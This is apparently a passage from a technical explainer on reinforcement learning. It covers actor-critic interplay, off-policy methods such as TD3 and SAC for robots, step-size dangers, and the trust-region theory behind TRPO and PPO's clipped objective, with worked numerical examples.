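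An A3C worker may compute its gradient from weights that other workers have already replaced. A2C, the synchronous version, waits until every worker has finished its segment, averages the gradients and makes one update. OpenAI's A2C implementation performed better than its asynchronous ones, and OpenAI found no evidence that the noise from asynchrony helps. PPO's clipping has no effect on the first gradient step after data collection, because the policy has not changed yet. Huang, Kanervisto and colleagues (2022) showed in *A2C is a special case of PPO* that if PPO takes only this one step on each batch and its other settings match A2C's, the two algorithms produce exactly the same models.

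### Feedback between actor and critic

A critic estimates the value of a policy that keeps changing. Suppose an update lets the drone recover from steep rolls that used to end in a crash. Those states are now worth more, but the critic's estimates still reflect the crashes, so the TD errors penalize commands that lead to a steep roll. The critic needs new data to correct its estimates, and by the time it has learned from that data, the policy has changed again.

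The lag depends on how fast the critic learns relative to the actor. If the true value of a state rises by 1 with each policy update and the critic closes 10 percent of the gap each time, the critic settles 9 behind. If it closes half the gap each time, it settles only 1 behind. Slowing the actor tenfold instead reduces the lag from 9 to 0.9.

Theorists therefore often give the critic a higher learning rate. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, analyzed methods in which the actor and critic learn on two time scales. In such methods, the actor's step size usually shrinks relative to the critic's until the ratio approaches zero (*Finite-time analysis of single-timescale actor-critic*, 2022). The policy then hardly changes while the critic learns, which makes convergence much easier to prove. Practical algorithms often separate the two rates less strictly. *On the Convergence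 of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2024) describes similar step sizes for both networks as more practical, and Sabatini and colleagues note that PPO trains its actor and critic in one joint update.

Limiting how far the policy may move per update can also reduce the critic's error. *Error Controlled Actor-Critic* (2021) derives an upper bound on this error and concludes that the error shrinks if the algorithm limits the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between successive policies.

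Training the critic faster can make it overfit the latest batch, so Schulman and colleagues update the actor before the critic. If the critic learned first and fitted the batch perfectly, every TD error in the batch could become zero, and the actor would have nothing to learn from.

The clearest evidence of feedback between actor and critic comes from an experiment by Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. They trained a critic on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and varied how quickly its bootstrapped targets followed its latest weights. With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged at every speed, although fast-moving targets made them more volatile. When the policy also learned from the critic, fast-moving targets made the estimates diverge.

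### Off-policy actor-critics

On-policy methods discard their data after each update, but a critic that estimates action values can keep them. Suppose the drone issued certain motor commands in a certain state, received a reward and moved to a new state. That record of the physics remains true whichever policy chose the commands. The critic's target needs only the current policy's choice in the new state:

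$$y = r + \gamma Q(s', \mu(s'))$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is a deterministic actor, which outputs one action instead of a distribution. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced this design as DDPG. The algorithm stores transitions in a replay buffer, trains the critic on random samples from it, and moves the actor's output in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises:

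$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)} \nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\right]$$

This update depends entirely on the critic. The actor searches for the actions with the highest estimates, including some that the critic overestimates.

Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and a critic's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. The estimates are right on average. But if an actor picks the action with the higher estimate, the chosen action's estimate is 11 three times in four, so it averages 10.5. Bootstrapping then carries the excess into the estimates for earlier states. If every step adds 0.5, the total overestimate approaches 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

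Fujimoto and colleagues tested DDPG's critic on two simulated tasks, one walking and one hopping. They compared its average estimate over 10,000 states with the actual returns of 1,000 episodes and found clear overestimation on both tasks. They describe a feedback loop in which the critic overestimates the value of a poor action, the actor adopts it, and later updates reinforce it.

Their remedy, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target:

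$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} Q_i'(s', \mu'(s') + \epsilon)$$

The primes mark target networks, copies whose weights slowly follow those of the trained networks. In the example, an independent second critic would have an average estimate of exactly 10 for the action that the first critic ranked highest. Real critics share some errors because they learn from the same buffer and the same targets, and Fujimoto and colleagues found that using the second critic alone left some overestimation. Taking the minimum of the two estimates gives an average of 9.75, which is slightly too low. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimation because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so the error is less likely to spread.

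TD3 also makes two critic updates for every actor update, so the critic learns faster than the actor, as the theory recommends. The small random term $\epsilon$ averages the target over similar actions, so the actor cannot exploit a narrow, accidental peak in the estimates.

Fujimoto and colleagues removed one component at a time on four tasks and found that taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates mattered most. Without it, the average return on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, fell from about 4,185 to 850, but the return on HalfCheetah rose slightly. Removing the delay in actor updates reduced the return on Hopper from 3,305 to 2,407 and made little difference on HalfCheetah.

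Soft Actor-Critic, or SAC, returns to a random policy and adds entropy to the reward at every step. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, reported that SAC performed very similarly across seeds, unlike other off-policy algorithms. Common versions of SAC now also take the minimum of two critics, but Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, got better results from the average. Their networks used layer normalization, which keeps signals inside a network on a steady scale, and they cite earlier work that found the minimum harmful when combined with it.

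Bootstrapping can also go wrong when a program mishandles timeouts. Simulators stop episodes after a fixed time, and a program that treats this like a crash sets the value of everything afterward to zero. For a drone flying steadily in a state worth 60, the target would then lose almost all of its value. PPO can approximately correct this by adding the critic's current estimate at the timeout, because it uses the data immediately. Sabatini and colleagues point out that in SAC a stored estimate would become outdated in the buffer, so they store the last state and recompute its value whenever they sample it.

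### Which family roboticists use

The choice between on-policy and off-policy learning depends largely on how easily new data can be collected. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends on-policy learning when simulation is easy to run and finds off-policy learning often preferable when a physical robot has to collect the experience. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) lists simple implementation and stable training among the advantages of on-policy methods for legged robots.

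PPO still outperforms other methods in some direct comparisons. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robots imitate recorded movements, trained one humanoid on 13 movements with five seeds each. PPO reached an average return of about 1,530, SAC 1,260 and TD3 1,080. All three used the same hyperparameter file, so part of the gap may come from settings that suit PPO better.

The case for PPO has weakened for complex robots in simulation. In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared PPO with a version of SAC that limits the size of the critic's weights, internal signals and gradients to keep errors from building up. Their method was only slightly better than PPO on 15 tasks with grippers and four-legged robots, but it was clearly better and took less time on ten tasks with humanoids and dexterous hands. They attribute this to the wider range of states and actions in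 a replay buffer, since a batch from one policy covers only a small part of what a robot with many joints can do.

Kim and colleagues also tested the policies on a real humanoid. Learning to walk stably on flat ground took about 20 minutes of simulated training with their method and about three hours with PPO. Learning to climb stairs took about four hours with their method and nearly 20 with PPO. Seo and colleagues likewise trained humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card, under pushes strong enough that PPO struggled.

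These results conflict with those of Sabatini and colleagues, whose version of SAC matched PPO's returns but took longer to train and varied more between seeds. They doubt that the gap in training time can easily be closed, because SAC needs larger networks, more gradient updates and a smaller learning rate. The teams used different networks and reward functions, so it is too early to say that off-policy training is generally faster. However, it is no longer safe to assume that PPO is the fastest choice for a humanoid.

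Off-policy methods have a clearer advantage when training on real robots. *Physical AI* describes a system called SERL that learned assembly, cable routing and object relocation on real robots in 25 to 50 minutes, with near-perfect success. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2026) uses a related method that draws half of its training data from stored demonstrations and makes several critic updates for each actor update. PPO has no comparable way to reuse demonstrations, and *FastTD3* (2025) lists this and the difficulty of fine-tuning on a real robot as PPO's main drawbacks.

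Some teams now use SAC in both stages. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) trained a humanoid with it in simulation and ran the policy outdoors without further training. In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), SAC and PPO performed equally well in simulation. On the real robots, both did much worse than SAC did after further training there. Introducing real data earlier in that further training improved performance but made the training less stable.

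## Why can one update ruin a policy, and how small must a safe update be?

A policy collects its own training data, so a bad update also damages the data for the next one. If an update makes the drone flip over soon after takeoff, the next rollout consists of short flights that end in a crash. The returns in that batch are all low and nearly equal, so the advantages are close to zero and the gradient contains little information about how to fly again. The batch also lacks the states in which the old policy flew well. An image classifier does not have this problem, because a bad step does not change its labeled photographs.

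Brunskill (2026) warns in *Lecture 6* of a Stanford reinforcement learning course that too large a step can make performance collapse, while too small a step makes progress unacceptably slow. The right step size also changes during training.

### Cliffs and starved states

In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) looked for such collapses in policies saved during training on Atari games and simulated control tasks. They estimated each policy's gradient from a million steps of experience and measured the return at points along its direction. In almost every task they found occasional cliffs, where the return holds steady or rises for a short distance and then drops sharply.

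They then trained 12 snapshots that faced a cliff and 12 that did not for a few more gradient steps, using eight combinations of learning rate and batch length. Some learning rates were far above normal to make sure the step reached the cliff. At the cliffs, A2C lost between 0.3 and 8.5 percent of its return, depending on the settings. At the other snapshots, its return rose with seven of the eight settings. PPO's average return changed by at most 0.4 percent at either kind of snapshot. This fits the idea that limited updates avoid cliffs, but PPO also gained almost nothing at the snapshots without cliffs, where A2C gained up to 4.4 percent. PPO may therefore have avoided the cliffs partly because its updates hardly changed the policy.

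Even PPO's updates can have very uneven results. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) made many updates from the same PPO policy, changing only the minibatch, the part of the rollout used for a gradient step. Averaged over ten seeds, the standard deviation of the updated policies' returns was 799 on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, and 106 on the four-legged Ant. They describe a closed loop in which chance events in the simulation affect the minibatches, and the resulting updates change which states the policy visits.

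Smaller steps do not always help. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) shows that in some control problems the return varies so irregularly with the policy's weights that no direction of improvement exists. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) uses a two-state problem to show that a policy can almost stop collecting useful data even when it follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. Staying in one state earns a reward of 1 per step, and staying in the other earns 2. The policy initially spends 80 percent of its time in the lower-reward state. The gradient weights each state by how often the policy visits it, so the policy learns to stay in the lower-reward state faster than it learns to stay in the higher-reward one. Before the policy improves, visits to the higher-reward state fall from 20 percent of the time to about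 one step in ten million, so an algorithm that relied on samples would have almost no data from the state it needed to learn about.

### Distance between policies

The learning rate limits how far the weights move, but the same movement of the weights can change one policy slightly and another completely. Two measures compare the policies themselves. The total variation divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is half the sum of the differences in probability:

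$$D_{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no actions. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The KL divergence is 0 for identical distributions, has no upper limit, and is not symmetric. If a policy's probabilities for two actions change from 50 percent each to 80 and 20 percent, the KL divergence is 0.22 from the old policy to the new one and 0.19 in the other direction. The total variation is 0.3.

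For two Gaussians with the same spread $\sigma$, the KL divergence is $(\Delta\mu)^2 / 2\sigma^2$, where $\Delta\mu$ is the distance between their means. Suppose an update moves the mean of a motor command by 0.1:

| Spread of the policy | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 50 | almost 1 |

The same update that barely changes a policy with a spread of 1 makes a policy with a spread of 0.01 almost never issue a command it would have issued before. Since successful training tends to reduce this spread, a learning rate that was safe early on can become dangerous later.

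Policies that choose from a short list of actions have a similar problem, because equal changes in a logit can change the probabilities by very different amounts. With two actions, raising the logit from 0 to 2 moves the probability of the first action from 50 to 88 percent, a KL divergence of 0.43. Raising it from 6 to 8 moves the probability from 99.75 to 99.97 percent, a KL divergence of 0.003.

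### The natural gradient

Kakade (2001), in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, proposed measuring the length of a step by how much it changes the policy. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the average KL divergence over the visited states is approximately

$$\bar{D}_{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2} \Delta\theta^T F \Delta\theta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)^T\right]$$

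The matrix $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, built from the same scores that REINFORCE uses. Among all small steps with the same KL divergence, a step along the natural gradient, $F^{-1} \nabla J(\theta)$, raises the return the most.

For the mean of a Gaussian, $F$ is $1/\sigma^2$, so the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $\sigma^2$. This makes steps shorter for narrow policies. The natural gradient step also doesn't depend on the arbitrary units of the weights. With the ordinary gradient, rescaling a weight so that its numerical value is ten times larger makes its gradient ten times smaller, and the same learning rate then moves the policy only a hundredth as far.

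On the two-state problem, the natural gradient reached the best policy about ten million times faster than the ordinary gradient. Kakade also tested it on Tetris. Greedy policy iteration, which switches at once to the actions with the highest estimated values, improved quickly and then played much worse. The ordinary gradient performed poorly. The natural gradient improved somewhat more slowly than the greedy method but did not degrade. It still needs a step length, and Kakade's method does not determine a safe one.

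### What the surrogate objective leaves out

To find a safe step length, an algorithm needs to predict the return of a new policy from the old policy's data. Kakade and Langford proved an exact formula for the difference, now known as the performance difference identity. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s d^{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s) A^\pi(s,a)$$

where $d^{\pi'}(s)$ is again the expected number of discounted visits to each state. The new policy's return is the old one's plus all the advantages that the new policy collects, as judged by the old policy's values. The proof adds up terms of the form $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$ along a trajectory of the new policy. The intermediate values cancel, as they did in the n-step advantage, and what remains is the new policy's return minus the old policy's value at the start.

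The algorithm cannot use this formula directly, because it doesn't know which states the new policy will visit. The surrogate objective replaces those visits with the old policy's:

$$L_\pi(\pi') = J(\pi) + \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s) A^\pi(s,a)$$

Probability ratios let the algorithm estimate the inner sum from old actions, just as they corrected the old batch in the two-action problem. The correction was exact there because the problem had only one state. With many states, an exact correction would also multiply the ratios of all the earlier actions in an episode. A hundred ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 13,800, and a hundred of 0.9 to about 0.00003, so the estimate would be extremely noisy. The surrogate objective avoids this noise by using only the current action's ratio, but this leaves an error because the states still come from the old policy.

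At the old policy, the surrogate objective and the true return have the same value and the same gradient, so a sufficiently small step that raises one also raises the other. A larger step may not. Suppose the drone can hold its course, for a return of 10, or bank steeply, for a return of 12 if it recovers and 0 if it crashes. The old policy banks 1 percent of the time and always recovers, so its average return is 10.02. The new policy always banks but recovers only half the time, because the update that increased banking also changed the weights used for recovery. The surrogate objective includes the full benefit of banking, 1.98, but scales the loss from crashes by the old policy's 1 percent banking rate. It therefore subtracts only 0.06 for crashes and predicts a gain of 1.92. Because the new policy banks on every flight, its true return falls by 4.02, to 6.

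### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford's remedy, conservative policy iteration, takes only a small part of the proposed change. In each state, the next policy is a mixture of the current policy and a target policy:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) = (1-\alpha)\pi(a \mid s) + \alpha \pi_{\text{target}}(a \mid s)$$

If the target is the drone policy that always banks, the change in return works out to

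$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) = 1.92\alpha - 5.94\alpha^2$$

The surrogate objective contains only the first term. The second term is quadratic because a crash requires two changes in behavior. The drone has to bank when the old policy would not have, and then fail to recover when the old policy would have. The return rises for any $\alpha$ below about 0.32, and the best choice, $\alpha = 0.16$, raises it by about 0.16. A full step with $\alpha = 1$ causes the loss of 4.02.

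In general, the algorithm does not know the quadratic term, but Kakade and Langford derived a limit on it. From that limit they obtained a step that always improves the policy, provided that the target's actions have a positive average advantage $\bar{A}$ over the states the current policy visits. With a largest reward of $R$, that step is

$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)^2 \bar{A}}{4R}$$

and it guarantees a gain of at least $(1-\gamma)\bar{A}^2/8R$. The price is very slow progress. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with rewards of at most 1 and an average advantage of 1, the new policy would follow the target once in 40,000 steps, for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125 on a scale that reaches 100.

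Mixtures are also awkward for neural networks because an exact mixture has to keep the earlier networks. More broadly, *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that the guarantees of mainstream algorithms hold only when the program stores values in a table or something close to one, while practical systems use networks. It proposes versions of policy iteration with guarantees that hold for any kind of function.

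### TRPO's theorem

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any pair of policies. Let $\alpha$ now be the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any state, and let $\epsilon$ be the size of the largest advantage of any action. Their Theorem 1 is

$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\alpha^2$$

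The proof runs both policies side by side with shared random numbers, a technique called coupling. If the total variation distance between them is at most $\alpha$ in every state, the draws can be arranged so that the policies choose different actions with probability at most $\alpha$ at each step. As long as they have chosen the same action at every step so far, they are in the same state, and the surrogate objective has no error.

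By step $t$, the probability that they have disagreed at least once is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. After a disagreement they may be in different states, and the error depends on how much the new policy's average advantage can differ between those states. In any state, that average is at most $2\alpha\epsilon$ in size. The old policy's average advantage is zero, so the new policy's average can differ from zero only through disagreements, which have probability $\alpha$ and change the advantage by at most $2\epsilon$. Two such averages differ by at most $4\alpha\epsilon$. Adding up the errors over time, with discounting, gives

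$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, 4\alpha\epsilon \left(1-(1-\alpha)^t\right) = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))} \le \frac{4\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

As with the drone, the error is quadratic because it takes one disagreement to reach a different state and another to act differently there.

The square of the total variation is never larger than the KL divergence, so the theorem also holds with $\alpha^2$ replaced by the largest KL divergence in any state:

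$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - C D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi, \pi'), \qquad C = \frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

An algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side at every update can never make the policy worse. The old policy is one of the candidates, and the right-hand side equals $J(\pi)$ for it, so the maximum is at least $J(\pi)$. The new policy's return is at least that maximum.

### How large a step the theorem covers

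Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the largest advantage is 1. Then $C = 4 \times 0.99 / 0.01^2 = 39{,}600$. Schulman and colleagues allowed a KL divergence of 0.01 per update in their experiments. Even if the divergence stayed within that limit in every state, the theorem would allow the return to fall 396 below the surrogate objective's prediction. Returns can only range from 0 to 100, so at this step size the guarantee rules out no possible return.

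Some of the 396 comes from simplifications. Sun, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*, restate the theorem using Pinsker's inequality, a sharper relation between the two divergences that limits $\alpha^2$ to at most half the KL divergence. This reduces the possible loss to 198. The last step of the proof adds much more to the possible loss because it replaces $1-\gamma(1-\alpha)$ with $1-\gamma$, which is accurate only when $\alpha$ is far smaller than $1-\gamma$. A KL divergence of 0.01 permits an $\alpha$ of up to 0.07, and without that replacement the possible loss is about 25.

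This version is no longer empty, but it still cannot guarantee improvement at that $\alpha$, because the predicted gain is at most $2\alpha\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or about 14, and the possible loss is 25. The gain can exceed the loss only if $\alpha$ is below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or about 0.01. The old and new policies must then agree on about 99 percent of actions in every state. For a single Gaussian motor command, the mean can then move by at most about 2.5 percent of the standard deviation, while a KL divergence of 0.01 permits 14 percent.

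Assuming that the largest advantage is 1 is also optimistic. An action that crashes the drone from a state worth 60 has an advantage of about −60, and an advantage of that size would make every loss calculated above 60 times larger. Sun and colleagues point out that TRPO's limit on the divergence does not depend on the size of the advantages, so an update within the limit may still harm the policy when some advantages are very large.

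### From the theorem to a working algorithm

Because the penalty $C$ leads to tiny steps, Schulman and colleagues replaced it in TRPO with a limit $\delta$ on the KL divergence, which they set to 0.01. They preferred a limit because a smaller penalty that worked reliably was hard to find. TRPO maximizes the surrogate objective over the policies within this limit, which form the trust region. With this change, the argument that the return can never fall no longer applies. An exact solution cannot lower the surrogate objective, because the old policy is within the limit, but the true return can fall by as much as the error term allows.

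TRPO also limits the average KL divergence over the states in the batch, because a separate limit for every state would be impractical. The coupling proof no longer applies, since it requires the old and new policies to be close in every state. If steep banks make up 1 percent of the states the drone visits and the policy stays the same everywhere else, an average limit of 0.01 permits a KL divergence of 1 in steep banks, which is enough to move the mean of a motor command by 1.4 standard deviations. If the same update makes the drone bank steeply more often, the drone will spend more time in the states where its policy changed most.

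Schulman and colleagues compared a limit on the policy's average change across states with a stricter limit on its change in every state. The stricter version learned somewhat more slowly but had a similar effect. They could run it only on a cart-pole task with a six-parameter policy, so the test is weak evidence about large networks.

The theorem also assumes exact advantages, while TRPO estimates them from samples. Achiam (2016) showed in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* that if the estimates can be wrong by up to $c$ in every state, the possible loss grows by $2c/(1-\gamma)$ times the average total variation. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 3 and an average total variation of 0.07 add 42 points to the possible loss.

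Finding the best policy inside the trust region is itself difficult, so TRPO approximates the surrogate objective by a straight line and the KL divergence by the quadratic formula with $F$. The solution lies along the natural gradient $x = F^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the estimated gradient. For the 33,500-parameter network that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari games, $F$ would have more than a billion entries. The conjugate gradient method avoids building it. It solves $Fx = g$ approximately through repeated products of $F$ with a vector, each of which costs about as much as a gradient. Ten rounds were enough, and using a tenth of the data for these products kept the extra cost low. TRPO then sets the length of the step so that the approximate KL divergence equals $\delta$:

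$$\Delta\theta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{x^T F x}} \; x$$

With this step, TRPO gives up the exact maximum that the guarantee requires. For the mean of a single Gaussian, the formula also gives a step of $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\sigma$, or 0.14 times the spread, however small the gradient is. A gradient that is almost pure noise therefore moves the mean as far as a reliable one does, and may move it in the wrong direction. Large batches reduce this risk, and Schulman and colleagues used between 50,000 and a million simulated steps per update for their robots.

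The approximations can fail for a step of this size, so TRPO ends with a line search. It computes the actual surrogate objective and average KL divergence on the batch, and shortens the step until the objective has improved and the divergence is within the limit. Without the line search, Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw steps that caused a catastrophic loss of performance. The search cannot detect every bad update, because it checks the surrogate objective, not the new policy's return. In the banking example, the surrogate objective would predict a gain of 1.92, and only the KL limit could stop the update.

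TRPO worked well in simulation despite these compromises. Schulman and colleagues trained simulated robots to swim, hop and walk, with five runs of each algorithm. TRPO learned all three gaits. The natural gradient with a fixed penalty, using the best of several step sizes, learned to swim but never to hop or walk forward. Because the two methods differ mainly in how they set the step length, this is good evidence that limiting the KL divergence of each update helps. The theorem cannot explain the success, though, because the steps were too large for it to guarantee improvement. The Atari results are weaker evidence because each game had only one run and the researchers reported large differences between runs.

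### Bounds on the average change

Achiam later proved a guarantee that uses the average divergence, as TRPO does:

$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2} \, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\left[D_{TV}(\pi', \pi)[s]\right]$$

Here $\epsilon'$ is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. The key step shows that the states a policy visits can shift only in proportion to the average change in its actions. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, the result limits the loss from one exact TRPO update to

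$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon'}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon' = 1$, this is about 1,400, even further from a useful guarantee than 396. An average limit lets the policy change completely in a rare state, so $\epsilon'$ can be as large as the largest single advantage. If the limit also held in every state, $\epsilon'$ would be at most 0.14 and the possible loss would return to 198. Achiam's bound therefore justifies the form of TRPO's constraint, but not the size of the steps. Brunskill's lecture credits a bound of this kind to a 2017 paper by Achiam, Held, Tamar and Abbeel. They also introduced Constrained Policy Optimization, a method that adds safety limits to training.

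For language models, the number of tokens in an answer, $T$, takes the place of $1/(1-\gamma)$, as *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows. *Stale but Stable* (2026) derives the exact error of a surrogate objective for this setting. With $R$ as the reward for the whole answer and $\rho_t$ as the probability ratio of token $t$, it is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\rho_t - 1)\left(1 - \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \rho_j\right)\right]$$

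Here too, a token contributes to the error only if both its own probability and the combined probability of the later tokens have changed. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the classical limits on this error grow with $T^2$ and become too large to guarantee anything for long answers. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, $T^2$ is a million, a hundred times the corresponding factor at $\gamma = 0.99$. The paper derives alternatives that grow with $T^{3/2}$ or only with $T$, and uses whichever limit is smallest for a given update.

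## How does PPO limit an update, and does the limit hold?

TRPO keeps an update small by solving a constrained problem. This requires a conjugate gradient solver and a line search, and it rules out networks that share weights between the policy and the critic. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) replaced the constraint with a modified objective that ordinary gradient ascent can optimize. In PPO, a sample stops contributing to the gradient once the probability of its action has moved far enough in the direction that increases the objective. This restrains the policy in practice but does not keep it within any fixed distance of the old one.

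### The clipped objective

Write $\rho_t$ for the probability ratio of sample $t$. The surrogate objective averages $\rho_t \hat{A}_t$ over the batch. PPO instead maximizes

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t, \; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the clip range. The clip function returns $\rho_t$ if it lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and the nearer end of that interval otherwise. With the usual value of 0.2, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

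There are four ways for a ratio to leave the interval, depending on the sign of the advantage and the direction of the change. Take advantages of 2 and −2:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | raises the action's probability |
| −2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.6 | none |
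| −2 | 1.5 | −3 | −2.4 | −3 | lowers the action's probability |

When a good action has become much more likely, or a bad one much less likely, the minimum is a constant and its gradient is zero. If the probability has instead moved the wrong way, the minimum uses the unclipped term, so later steps can undo the error. Such errors can happen because all samples share the network's weights, and a step that improves the objective for most of the batch may make a particular good action less likely.

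Without the minimum in PPO's objective, the gradient would vanish on both sides of the clipping range, and a policy change in the wrong direction would go uncorrected. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) tested that version, and it failed on every task tested.

The minimum also makes the clipped objective a lower bound on the surrogate objective, but not on the true return. In the earlier example of the banking drone, the surrogate predicted a gain, but the return fell.

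### The training loop

In each iteration, PPO runs the current policy in $N$ copies of the simulator for $T$ steps each. It computes an advantage for every step with GAE, cutting the sum off at the end of the $T$-step segment. It then shuffles the $NT$ samples, divides them into minibatches and takes one gradient step on each minibatch. A full pass over the batch is called an epoch, and after several epochs PPO discards the batch and collects a new one.

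For simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues used batches of 2,048 time steps, minibatches of 64 and ten epochs, which makes 320 gradient steps on each batch. For Atari games, they used eight simulators with 128 time steps each, minibatches of 256 and three epochs, which makes only 12. Plain REINFORCE would take one gradient step per batch.

If the actor and critic share weights, the algorithm maximizes a combined objective:

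$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[L_t^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) - c_1\left(V_\theta(s_t) - V_t^{\text{targ}}\right)^2 + c_2\, S[\pi_\theta](s_t)\right]$$

The second term trains the critic toward its target. The third is an entropy bonus like the one in A3C. On Atari, the coefficients were 1 for the critic term and 0.01 for the entropy bonus. The robot experiments used separate networks for the policy and the critic, and no entropy bonus.

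The paper also describes a variant without clipping, which subtracts $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the surrogate objective as a penalty. After each update, the algorithm measures the average divergence and compares it with a target. It halves $\beta$ if the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles $\beta$ if it is above 1.5 times the target. The new $\beta$ applies only to the next update, so the algorithm does not undo an update that was too large. Schulman and colleagues occasionally saw such updates.

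### The 2017 ablation

To compare the limits, Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven simulated robotics tasks with three seeds each, running each for a million steps. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1, then averaged the 21 runs for each setting.

| Limit | Best setting tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.39 |
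| Clipping | $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.82 |
| Adaptive KL penalty | target of 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta = 3$ | 0.72 |

Every limit tested did far better than no limit. The average score without a limit was negative because of HalfCheetah, where training without a limit on updates produced a policy much worse than the initial random one.

The ranking among the limits is less certain. A clip range of 0.1 scored 0.76 and one of 0.3 scored 0.70, so the choice of $\epsilon$ mattered as much as the choice between clipping and a KL penalty. With three seeds per task and no error bars, a gap of 0.08 could easily be partly due to chance. The version without a limit kept the same learning rate and ten epochs, so the test shows that 320 unrestrained steps on one batch are harmful, but not that clipping is the only way to prevent the harm.

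PPO also beat the other algorithms in the paper, including TRPO and A2C, on almost all of the robotics tasks. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average score over all of training on 30 games, against 18 for ACER, an actor-critic method with a replay buffer. By the end of training, however, ACER led on 28 games and PPO on 19.

### What a clip range of 0.2 allows

The clip limits the relative change in an action's probability, so it allows larger absolute changes for actions that were already likely. With a clip range of 0.2, a sample with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its action's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, or from 0.01 to 0.012. If there are only two actions, the first change gives a KL divergence of 0.02 and the second about 0.0002. An action that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to be clipped, which is impossible, so the clip never stops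 positive-advantage samples from raising its probability.

Wang and colleagues warn that the tight limit on rare actions can trap a policy that initially gives the best action a low probability. If each update stopped exactly at the limit, raising a probability from 0.01 to above 0.5 would take 22 updates, and training would have to keep sampling the action and estimating its advantage correctly throughout. Their variants that limit the KL divergence do not have this bias against rare actions, and the policies they trained stayed noticeably more random.

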